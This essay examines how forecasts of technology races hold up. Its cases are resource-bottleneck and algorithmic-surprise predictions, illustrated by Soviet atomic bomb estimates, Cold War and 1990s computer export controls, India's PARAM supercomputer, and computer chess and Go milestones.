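# Hardware Limits and Algorithmic Surprises as Predictors of Progress in Computing and AI

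## Two ways to forecast a technology race, and how to score them

Technological forecasting means predicting what a technology will do by a given date, or when it will reach a given goal. Governments and companies rely on it most in a race, when they want to know how many years a rival needs to build a bomb, break a code or match a computer program. One common approach is to count the resources required. A bomb takes a certain mass of uranium, and a large calculation takes a certain number of chips running for a certain number of hours, so anyone without enough uranium or chips will have to wait. The weakness of this approach is that someone may find a better method that needs less of the resource.

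### Hardware, methods and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A job of 10^23 FLOP would take about three years on a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, or a little over a day on a thousand such machines.

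Developers can therefore get more compute by buying more chips, running them for longer or waiting for better ones. The best-known regularity about better chips is Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubles about every two years (Stack Overflow, *Forget Moore’s Law. Algorithms drive technology forward*, 2021). That is growth of roughly 1.4x a year. Forecasters often stretch the law to cover speed or price. Compute can grow faster than Moore's law if developers spend more. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute that developers use to train frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given date) has grown 5x a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen only 1.49x a year since 2023. Rising budgets account for most of the difference, with training costs climbing 3.5x a year.

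Better methods reduce the amount of computation a task needs. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of a million entries may have to read all of them. If the list is alphabetical, they can find the name in about twenty steps by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain it. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed result.

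Gains from faster hardware and better algorithms multiply. Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* describes a set of calculations that came to run 43 million times faster. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms supplied the remaining factor of about 43,000. Researchers combine the two gains in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year.

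### Bottleneck forecasts and algorithmic surprises

A bottleneck forecast is a prediction based on the supply of a physical or financial input, such as uranium, chips, power or capital. An algorithmic surprise is a new method that changes the compute needed for a result by much more than forecasters expected. A large but steady improvement that everyone expected does not count as a surprise.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, make nearly the same distinction, between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work on a problem that people can be confident will be solved with enough effort and resources. Project managers estimate grind fairly well, and Moore's law is the extreme case, since the efforts of very many engineers average out into a smooth curve. A goal requires insight when it depends on an idea that nobody has had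 yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the prime numbers, and they asked how anyone would predict when it will be solved.

That date turned out to be 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, the AI model of his employer, Anthropic (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of code in a language that computers can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. This complicates the distinction a little, because a problem chosen to represent pure insight was solved, at least in part, by a model whose abilities result from years of growth in compute. Armstrong and his co-authors had acknowledged that the difference was one of degree.

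The distinction between input forecasts and outcome forecasts matters more for scoring. An input forecast predicts how much of a resource will exist at a given date, and an outcome forecast predicts when a result will arrive, such as the defeat of a champion or the breaking of a code. Bottleneck reasoning turns an input forecast into an outcome forecast by adding a claim about how much of the input is enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who expects AI to arrive when computers reach some level of performance and uses Moore's law to estimate the date. Even if Moore's law holds exactly, the date depends on the expert's judgement that this level is enough. Compute-based forecasts of human-level AI, which go back to the 1970s, all have this structure.

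Even when chips arrive on schedule, the result can come years late because the forecaster underestimated the computing power required, or years early because a better method reduced it. The two errors can also cancel, so that a forecaster gets credit for a correct date based on wrong premises.

### The threshold formula

Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor every year. After *t* years it equals its present value multiplied by that factor *t* times over. Setting this equal to the amount the goal requires, and solving for *t*, gives:

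years to goal = log(required compute / present compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Any logarithm base works. The yearly growth is the growth in physical compute multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The required compute must be the amount needed with the starting year's methods. The growth term already includes later algorithmic improvements, so lowering the requirement as well would count them twice.

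A goal that needs a million times today's effective compute is six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. If hardware grows 3x a year and methods don't improve, reaching it takes 6 / log₁₀(3), or about 12.6 years. If methods also improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x a year and reaching the goal takes 6 / log₁₀(9), or about 6.3 years. At the pace of Moore's law alone, it would take about 40 years.

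The 3x figure for methods is close to a published estimate. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the compute that a language model needs for a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and it counts better training data along with better algorithms. If compute also grows 5x a year, the million-fold gap closes in 6.0 years at the low end of that interval, 3.5 at the best guess and 2.5 at the high end, a spread of three and a half years.

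An error in the estimated size of the gap also shifts the forecast date only slightly if growth is fast. A forecaster who misjudges the required compute by a factor of ten is wrong by about 2.1 years when effective compute grows 3x a year, and by about one year when it grows 9x. At the pace of Moore's law, the same mistake shifts the date by 6.6 years. The same calculation converts a rival's compute shortage into a delay, assuming both sides grow at the same rate and use the same methods. It underlies the case for export controls on AI chips, which are government rules that ban sales to named countries or require a license for them.

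Steady progress raises the growth rate in the formula's denominator, while a surprise shrinks the gap in the numerator. A sudden thousand-fold gain in efficiency removes three of the six orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by 6.3 years in the hardware-only case.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with identifying what it held fixed. Many bottleneck forecasts hold the method fixed, often without the forecaster noticing. Others assume a constant budget or a rival who gets no outside help. Writing the assumption down shows which term of the formula was wrong and distinguishes a forecaster who miscounted the chips from one who counted them correctly but missed a new algorithm.

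The scorer next records the direction of the error. A forecast was too slow if the result arrived before the forecast date, and too fast if it arrived after. If the date has passed without the result, the scorer can give only a minimum for the error.

The size of an error can be measured in years or as a factor, the ratio between the forecast quantity and the true one. Both are useful because a tenfold error can mean one year or nearly seven, depending on the rate of growth. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden jumps in technological trends, shows how to score errors in years. It measures how many years early a result came relative to the earlier trend. If a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new device took it to 800, the device delivered a hundred years of progress in five and so came 95 years early.

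The number depends heavily on the curve fitted to past data, however. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years when measured against the usual linear or exponential trends, but none of more than ten years against a hyperbolic trend, which steepens over time. The number also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar.

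Some forecasts can't be scored. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the track record of predictions made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is clear enough to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody said what accuracy counts as reliable. Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, and their exercises rarely included a simple baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, to help distinguish easy forecasts from hard ones.

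A fair score also avoids hindsight by judging a forecast on what the forecaster could have known at the time. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that a significant advance on language, abstraction or machine self-improvement was possible in two months. This was wildly wrong, but the organisers were among the most accomplished people in computing, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time.

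### Where the record misleads

People enjoy collecting bad predictions more than accurate ones. Scientific American's *Use It Better*, for example, lists the worst technology predictions of all time. Muehlhauser noticed that both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting also choose their examples selectively, with optimists citing a few prescient forecasts and sceptics citing a few disasters.

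Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls at a steady average rate with random shocks. They made forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies and compared them with the actual costs. One formula described the spread of the errors across all these technologies and time horizons. Costs are inputs, so this is good evidence that inputs can be forecast, but it doesn't show whether forecasters can predict when outcomes will occur.

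Evidence about surprises is selective in the same way. AI Impacts found a jump worth at least ten years of progress in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had gone looking for jumps and describes its rate as a loose upper bound. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a broader survey, found that around half of all algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that they changed where people could use them. A forecaster who ignored better methods would therefore have done tolerably well on half the families and very badly on 14%. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families gained at least as much from better methods as from better hardware.

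Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that algorithms produced gains 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, mostly in small steps that look smooth over years. She too warns that fast-improving problems get reported most, and she trusts competitions, whose organisers pick the test in advance, more than retrospective accounts.

Some published forecasts are bounds rather than best guesses, and the fair test for them is whether the bound held. An agency that recommends a length for encryption keys wants a date before which a break is very unlikely, so it adds a margin for faster machines and undiscovered methods. If the code is still unbroken twenty years after that date, the agency has not made a twenty-year error. Estimates of the earliest date an enemy could have a weapon are also bounds.

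The hardest problem is dividing credit between hardware and algorithms, because they improve together. Analysts usually measure total progress, subtract what hardware should have delivered and assign the remainder to algorithms. That remainder also includes any error in the hardware estimate and any gain from better data. Direct experiments avoid some of this problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped out a small language model's modern components one at a time. They measured how many times more compute the model then needed to reach the same score, a factor called the component's compute-equivalent gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but the components together delivered 7.9-fold. Crediting each invention separately can therefore overstate their combined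 effect by a factor of nearly three.

Some gains, called scale-dependent improvements, also grow with the amount of compute used. In the same experiments the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, by Epoch AI's reading of the results. If that pattern is general, the two numbers multiplied in the threshold formula's growth term are not independent, and a developer whose compute stops growing also loses part of the gain from better methods. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. It also offers the rival explanation that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. In that case, researchers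 with a fixed supply of chips might have looked for methods that suit small amounts of compute, and found some.

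## Denying rivals uranium and computers, 1945 to 1999

A government that withholds an input from a rival is acting on a forecast that the shortage will hold the rival back for long enough to matter. The United States and its allies tried this with uranium in the 1940s and with computers from 1950 until the end of the century. Officials included dates in their uranium forecast, and declassified papers make it possible to check how accurate they were.

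### The uranium monopoly

In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium around the world. Its chairman, General Leslie Groves, also ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He wanted to secure ore for that project and to control the world market, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

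In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), dated 3 December, Groves reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of current uranium output. Looking ten years ahead, and counting large low-grade deposits that a country might mine if it ignored the expense, he put their share at 35%, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He thought the Russian ore would stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The 97% therefore described existing mines at ordinary prices. Few people had looked for more uranium, because before the war it was used mainly as a yellow pigment.

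### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In spring 1945 Groves said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had written in autumn 1944 that the Soviets could do it in three or four. In September 1945, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* gave a range of four to twenty years, based on expert opinion.

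The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The table compares that date with Bush and Conant's forecast and with the forecasts collected in Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster | Made | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | autumn 1944 | 1947 to 1948 | 1 to 2 years too fast |
| Groves | spring 1945 | 1965 | about 16 years too slow |
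| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | about 2 years too slow |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too slow |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | about 2 years too slow |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | up to 4 years too slow |
| US intelligence | July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too slow |
| British intelligence | July 1948 | January 1951 | over a year too slow |

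American intelligence analysts also gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, but the Soviet test came about ten months before that. The analysts circulated the mid-1953 estimate again on 24 August 1949, five days before the explosion. They repeated it in September, three days before President Truman announced the test, as Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

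Groves knew more secrets than any of the physicists, but his forecast of when the Soviets would build a bomb was much less accurate. Some of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them able. Groves judged the problem to be industrial, and in 1948 he told American magazine readers that Moscow would need a decade even with the full blueprints, as War on the Rocks recounts. He was right about the obstacles. Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage and the ruined state of heavy industry slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves did not account for Stalin's willingness to strip the civilian economy to overcome them. He had named that condition in his own letter, then made his forecast as if it would not be met.

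The physicists' better scores should be discounted somewhat, because many forecasters never said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin also points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

### How the intelligence estimate went wrong

The CIA's analysts had almost no information from inside the Soviet Union, so they worked from uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. Their figures for Soviet reserves came from prewar geological surveys. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

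Better evidence was already arriving from a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who had reported that his plant was making very pure metallic calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. That was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts took this as a sign of two large reactors, decided that Soviet ore reserves could not supply them, and concluded that the programme was going badly. Assuming that the Soviets would then proceed at the American pace, they set January 1950 as the earliest possible date for one bomb.

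The analysts underestimated the supply and also compared it with the needs of two large reactors, though a first bomb needed far less ore. The first Soviet production reactor started with 150 tons of uranium (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*), so even the 514 tons of oxide was enough to fill it roughly three times.

By July 1949 American analysts had raised their estimate of Soviet ore. A State Department cover note to that month's estimate gives the most probable Soviet stock as 1,325 tons of oxide, and the official who wrote it now treated heavy water as the limiting factor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, and either heavy water or very pure graphite will do. American intelligence had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but had not heard even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite. If the Soviets relied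 on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The analysts had allowed for the possibility of graphite, which the Soviets did use, and this is partly why their earliest date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1950. Their most probable date was still mid-1953.

### Where the Soviet ore came from

In May 1945 the laboratory of Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, had seven tons of uranium oxide, and Soviet teams were searching Germany for more. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that a large shipment had gone to a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and in the tenth they found over 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a tannery. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) reports that it came from Belgian Congo ore that Germany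 had seized during the war, so some of the Soviet supply came from the same mines whose ore Groves had cornered.

The Soviets found about 300 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. Oleynikov calculates that this was enough to start both their first research reactor, which took 46 tons, and their first production reactor. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the German uranium had saved a year.

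After that the Soviets had to mine uranium. Central Asian ore held about 0.07% uranium in 1946, and the main enterprise there dug 18,000 tons of it that year to recover seven tons of metal. Ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia was about twice as rich. By Ichikawa's account, 62 of the 100.8 tons of uranium the Soviet Union obtained in 1946 came from abroad, and until 1950 imports were sometimes three or four times domestic output. Steury instead credits deposits in the Urals, which are not among the early mines Ichikawa lists.

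Moscow secured the Czech ore with a secret treaty on 23 November 1945, ten days before Groves wrote his letter. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, thinks its drafters may have copied the contract that gave the Americans and British the Congo's ore. Moscow disregarded the cost of production. Nearly half the workers at the Czech mines in 1948 were German prisoners of war. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), puts the whole Soviet project at over 600,000 people in 1951, about 300,000 of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

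### Espionage, and the length of the delay

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb and spied for Moscow, supplied a sketch of the weapon and the method of detonating it by implosion, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it reacts. Historians broadly agree that this sped up the Soviet project, but that the Soviets could have built a bomb without it. In 1941, before they received any of this material, Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb needed about ten kilograms of fissile material. According to the Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, the best estimates are that the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage. By that reckoning, espionage saved them two or three years. American analysts did not account for espionage, and as late as July 1950 they thought that the Soviets had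 gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

It is less clear how long the ore monopoly delayed the bomb. Kurchatov's "year" refers to the time the German uranium saved, which suggests how much longer a worse shortage would have delayed the Soviets. That year can't simply be added to the two or three years saved by espionage, because the Soviets worked on the reactors and the weapon design at the same time, and the slower of the two set the date.

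The Manhattan Project's pace provides another check. The Americans took about three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has since been faster. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had a bomb in four years. If the American pace is close to the minimum, then the ore shortage, the war damage and every other handicap delayed the Soviets by only about half a year, after subtracting the time they saved through spies and captured uranium. Without those gains, the delay might have reached three years or so. Either delay would have mattered to Moscow, but both are far short of the fifteen to twenty years that Groves was promising the Senate in 1945.

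### CoCom and Soviet computers

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal committee of the United States, most of its NATO allies and, from 1952, Japan. It met in Paris and kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to the Soviet bloc without one another's consent. Steury attributes the April 1946 restrictions on uranium equipment to CoCom, but Western governments founded it only in November 1949, so the earlier controls must have been national. CoCom closed in March 1994.

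Soviet engineers at first did well without Western machines. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kyiv had a working computer by 1951, and his BESM-6, in production from 1968, performed about a million operations a second, which was respectable beside the American machines of the mid-1960s. But in 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to build a shared family of computers, called Ryad, that copied IBM's System/360. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) describes the effort. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and the copies appeared around 1972. Copies of its successor, the System/370 of 1970, followed in the late 1970s, so the lag in mainframes stayed at seven or eight years.

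The Soviet lag was longer in supercomputers. The American Cray-1 reached its first customer in 1976, but a roughly comparable Soviet machine, the Elektronika SS BIS, was not ready until around 1990.

CoCom was not the only cause of the Soviet lag. The 1969 decision to copy a Western machine would have meant a delay of several years whatever the West did, because copying can't start until the original is on sale. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives. The controls made catching up slower and more expensive, since the Soviets had to steal or smuggle what other countries could buy. In 1983 customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized parts of an advanced American VAX computer that a smuggler had routed through South Africa, but many other shipments got through. Stolen machines were of limited help, because copying a chip also takes production equipment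 and the skill to run it.

CoCom's restrictions held back Soviet computing for decades but had less effect on Soviet weapons. Soviet physicists designed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s with very little computing power, and Holloway credits them with doing so independently.

### The American thresholds of the 1990s

After the Cold War, the United States continued to control exports of fast computers, mainly to keep them out of nuclear and missile programmes. The controls used a performance threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a machine's specifications. Regulators used a performance threshold again for AI chips in 2022.

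Until early 1994 the government treated any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration then raised the threshold to 1,500. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four groups with different limits. Buyers in the third group, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian use and above 2,000 for military use. In July 1999 the administration announced that it would raise these limits to 12,300 for civilian use and 6,500 for military use.

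These thresholds applied to different sets of buyers, so the comparison is rough, but the rise from 195 to 12,300 is a factor of 63 in about five and a half years. Moore's law would account for a factor of six or seven. Much of the rest came about because companies had begun to build fast machines by putting many ordinary microprocessors in one cabinet. A customer could buy a small model below the threshold and add processors later. In 1994 NASA researchers linked sixteen office-grade PCs into a parallel computer called Beowulf. By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold.

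In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) asked which computers officials could still control. Officials can easily track a machine that has a few dozen owners and needs the maker's engineers to install it, but not one that fits through a door, accepts upgrades and is sold by dealers in the thousands. Controls make sense only if some militarily important work needs more computing power than the uncontrollable machines provide. They estimated that machines of up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable in 1995 and expected that limit to reach about 7,000 by 1997. They found important American military applications that needed around 7,000 MTOPS and others that needed 10,000 or more.

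The government's 7,000 MTOPS threshold for civilian buyers matched the study's forecast for 1997. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the decision in 1998. It found that the study gave too little evidence that exports of these machines could not be controlled, and that officials had not properly assessed what rivals might do with them. The criticism is fair, since a weapons laboratory may be unable to get, install or maintain a machine even when many are on the market.

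In 1996 and 1997, two Russian weapons laboratories obtained American computers, made by Silicon Graphics and IBM, without the required licences. Congress responded in 1997 by making companies give advance notice of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. The controls failed to stop these sales, but the laboratories' interest in a handful of mid-range machines suggests that the restrictions had been hindering them.

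### India's PARAM

In the second half of the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer. American officials refused because they feared it would help India design nuclear weapons and missiles. They approved a smaller single-processor Cray for forecasting the monsoon. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, under the engineer Vijay Bhatkar, and gave it three years to produce a supercomputer of its own.

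Bhatkar's team delivered the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It connected many cheap processors called transputers, which the British company Inmos designed for this kind of use, instead of trying to reproduce Cray's very fast, specialised ones. The target was a peak of a billion operations a second, about twice the peak of the Cray that India had been refused. Few programs came near the PARAM's peak, because scientists had to rewrite their code so that many processors could share the work, which the Cray's users didn't have to do.

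Measured by peak speed, the refusal set India back about four years. The setback was greater for scientists with existing programs, and the government also used money and engineers to build a machine it would otherwise have bought. But India gained a design team that later built larger machines, including the PARAM 10000 of 1998, which used processors from the American company Sun. The new method got around a ban on complete supercomputers, but it still depended on foreign chips that India could still buy.

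## Chess, Go and mathematical solvers: machines against methods, 1957 to 2021

Forecasts about chess and Go are easier to score than forecasts about bombs or supercomputers. The rules stay the same, players have numerical ratings, and the date when the machine won is on record. Researchers can also run a modern program at the speed of an old computer, which helps separate the effect of better machines from the effect of better methods.

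### Forecasting a chess champion

In a 1957 lecture written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. The lecture, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, does not estimate how much computing power chess would take. Simon and Newell based their prediction on the pace of research and on a few recent programs, such as one that proved mathematical theorems and one that played a fair game of checkers.

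According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), MacHack-6 became the first program to play as well as an average tournament player in 1966. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In an email exchange the following year, Simon told Rapaport that his prediction was "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would repeat it for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

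Extrapolating from computing power would have suggested a longer wait. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that the computing power used by chess programs grew by about 38% a year after 1957. At that rate, it would grow 25-fold in ten years and about 400,000-fold in the forty years to Deep Blue, though nobody in 1957 knew either number.

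Programmers later found a usable link between speed and strength. A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each of them and so on, then scores the positions at the end of each sequence. Each extra ply, or move by one player, multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as one strong reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined, which reduces the 38 to about six. Over eight plies this cuts the number of positions by a factor of 2.6 million, so even the "brute force" programs of the 1970s depended on a better method.

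Each extra ply added about 200 points to a program's Elo rating. The Elo system converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 91%. An average tournament player is rated around 1,500, and Kasparov was rated about 2,850.

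The Deep Blue team planned its hardware assuming that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. Its earlier machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of just over 2,600, roughly 250 points below Kasparov. By the team's rule, an 18-fold speed-up would have closed the gap. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues announced plans for a much larger increase, to a billion positions a second. They expected the new machine to play its first game in 1992, and thought the extra speed alone might make it stronger than any human.

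Deep Blue won five years after that date, searching 200 million positions a second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought. If Deep Blue was roughly Kasparov's equal, each tenfold increase in speed had added closer to 100 rating points than 200, and the rule understated the compute required by a factor of about 15. One reason is that extra depth helps less as programs get stronger. Grace describes tests on the Belle chess machine in which each extra ply was worth about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000 and less after that. Deep Thought's American rating may also have been a little high by international standards. The planned thousandfold speed-up was large enough to cover these errors, but the hardware came late and was slower than promised.

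Kasparov underestimated chess computers. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

### Forecasting Go

Eleven weeks after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted him and described the two main obstacles. A Go player chooses among about 200 moves, compared with 35 in chess, so a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half per move to look fourteen moves ahead. Even that search would have helped little, because nobody had a formula that could judge a Go position, whereas in chess counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning.

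Faster hardware would have overcome the first obstacle well within Hut's century. A year and a half is about 260,000 times the three minutes that a tournament chess player has for an average move. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap in 36 years, by 2033. Thompson and colleagues find that the compute used by Go programs grew 95% a year after 1990, and at that rate it would take about 19 years, until 2016. A computer did beat one of the world's best players that year, but the agreement in dates is a coincidence, because the winning program did not search that way.

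Hut's forecast therefore depended on the second obstacle, which programmers began to overcome in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. The method judges a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins, so it needs no formula. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips for Deep Thought, still favoured the older approach. In an article quoted in prostoalex's *Cracking Go*, he guessed that a machine searching a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough for Go at the highest level. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied that Monte Carlo methods were obviously the most promising direction.

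AlphaGo, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo search with neural networks that proposed moves and judged positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) recounts. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the first win, reported that experts had predicted beating an elite professional would take at least ten more years.

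The earlier trend in Go would have given a much better date. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of stones the weaker player may place on the board before the game starts. Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. In 2012 the program Zen beat the top professional Takemiya Masaki with a five-stone start, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. At one stone a year, programs would have closed that gap in 2017.

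The trend also worked fairly well from further back. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, records that late in 1997 a program with an eleven-stone handicap beat two of three young trainee professionals. If the best professionals were about three stones stronger than the trainees, a gain of one stone a year predicts a win against them without a handicap in 2011, and four stones every five years predicts one in 2015. The 2011 date is probably too early because the 1997 result overstated the program's strength. People who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it after giving it a much larger handicap.

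In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and expected superhuman play in four years. The table includes his forecast and its score.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too fast |
| Kasparov | January 1988 | No computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | November 1988 | At least 11 years too slow |
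| Deep Thought's designers | 1990 | A machine due in 1992 might be stronger than Kasparov | 1997 | 5 years too fast |
| Hut | July 1997 | Computers beat humans at Go in 2097 or later | 2016 | About 81 years too slow |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman Go in 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too fast |
| Experts cited by Google | before 2016 | Elite Go professional beaten in 2026 or later | 2016 | About 10 years too slow |

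AlphaGo was an algorithmic surprise to Hut and the experts, but not to someone who extended the trend line. But the trend partly reflected rising budgets. The Zen program that reached a high amateur rank in 2011 ran on 26 processor cores, while the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. If DeepMind had not been willing to pay for that much hardware, the win might well have come later than the trend implied.

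### How much credit compute deserves

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much extra compute improves results. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to the 2019 computer championship, and their Go data start in 1990. They also covered weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and BP's success in finding oil under the sea. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The slope of the line is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

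| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error falls by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

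They conclude that compute mattered at least as much as everything else combined in most of these fields, and that steady progress needs exponentially growing compute. Some of the evidence is thin, since only five protein-folding programs had usable compute figures, and for oil they had to drop three of the four companies they planned to study. They also date Deep Blue's win to 1996, but Kasparov won that year's match, as McCarthy's review *AI as Sport* (1997) notes.

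Grace had attributed much less to hardware, about half of the progress in both chess and Go. She estimated the contribution of faster machines from tests that ran the same program at different speeds, and credited software with the rest. She calls her chess estimates "very noisy", and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* reports low confidence in her overall comparison of hardware and software.

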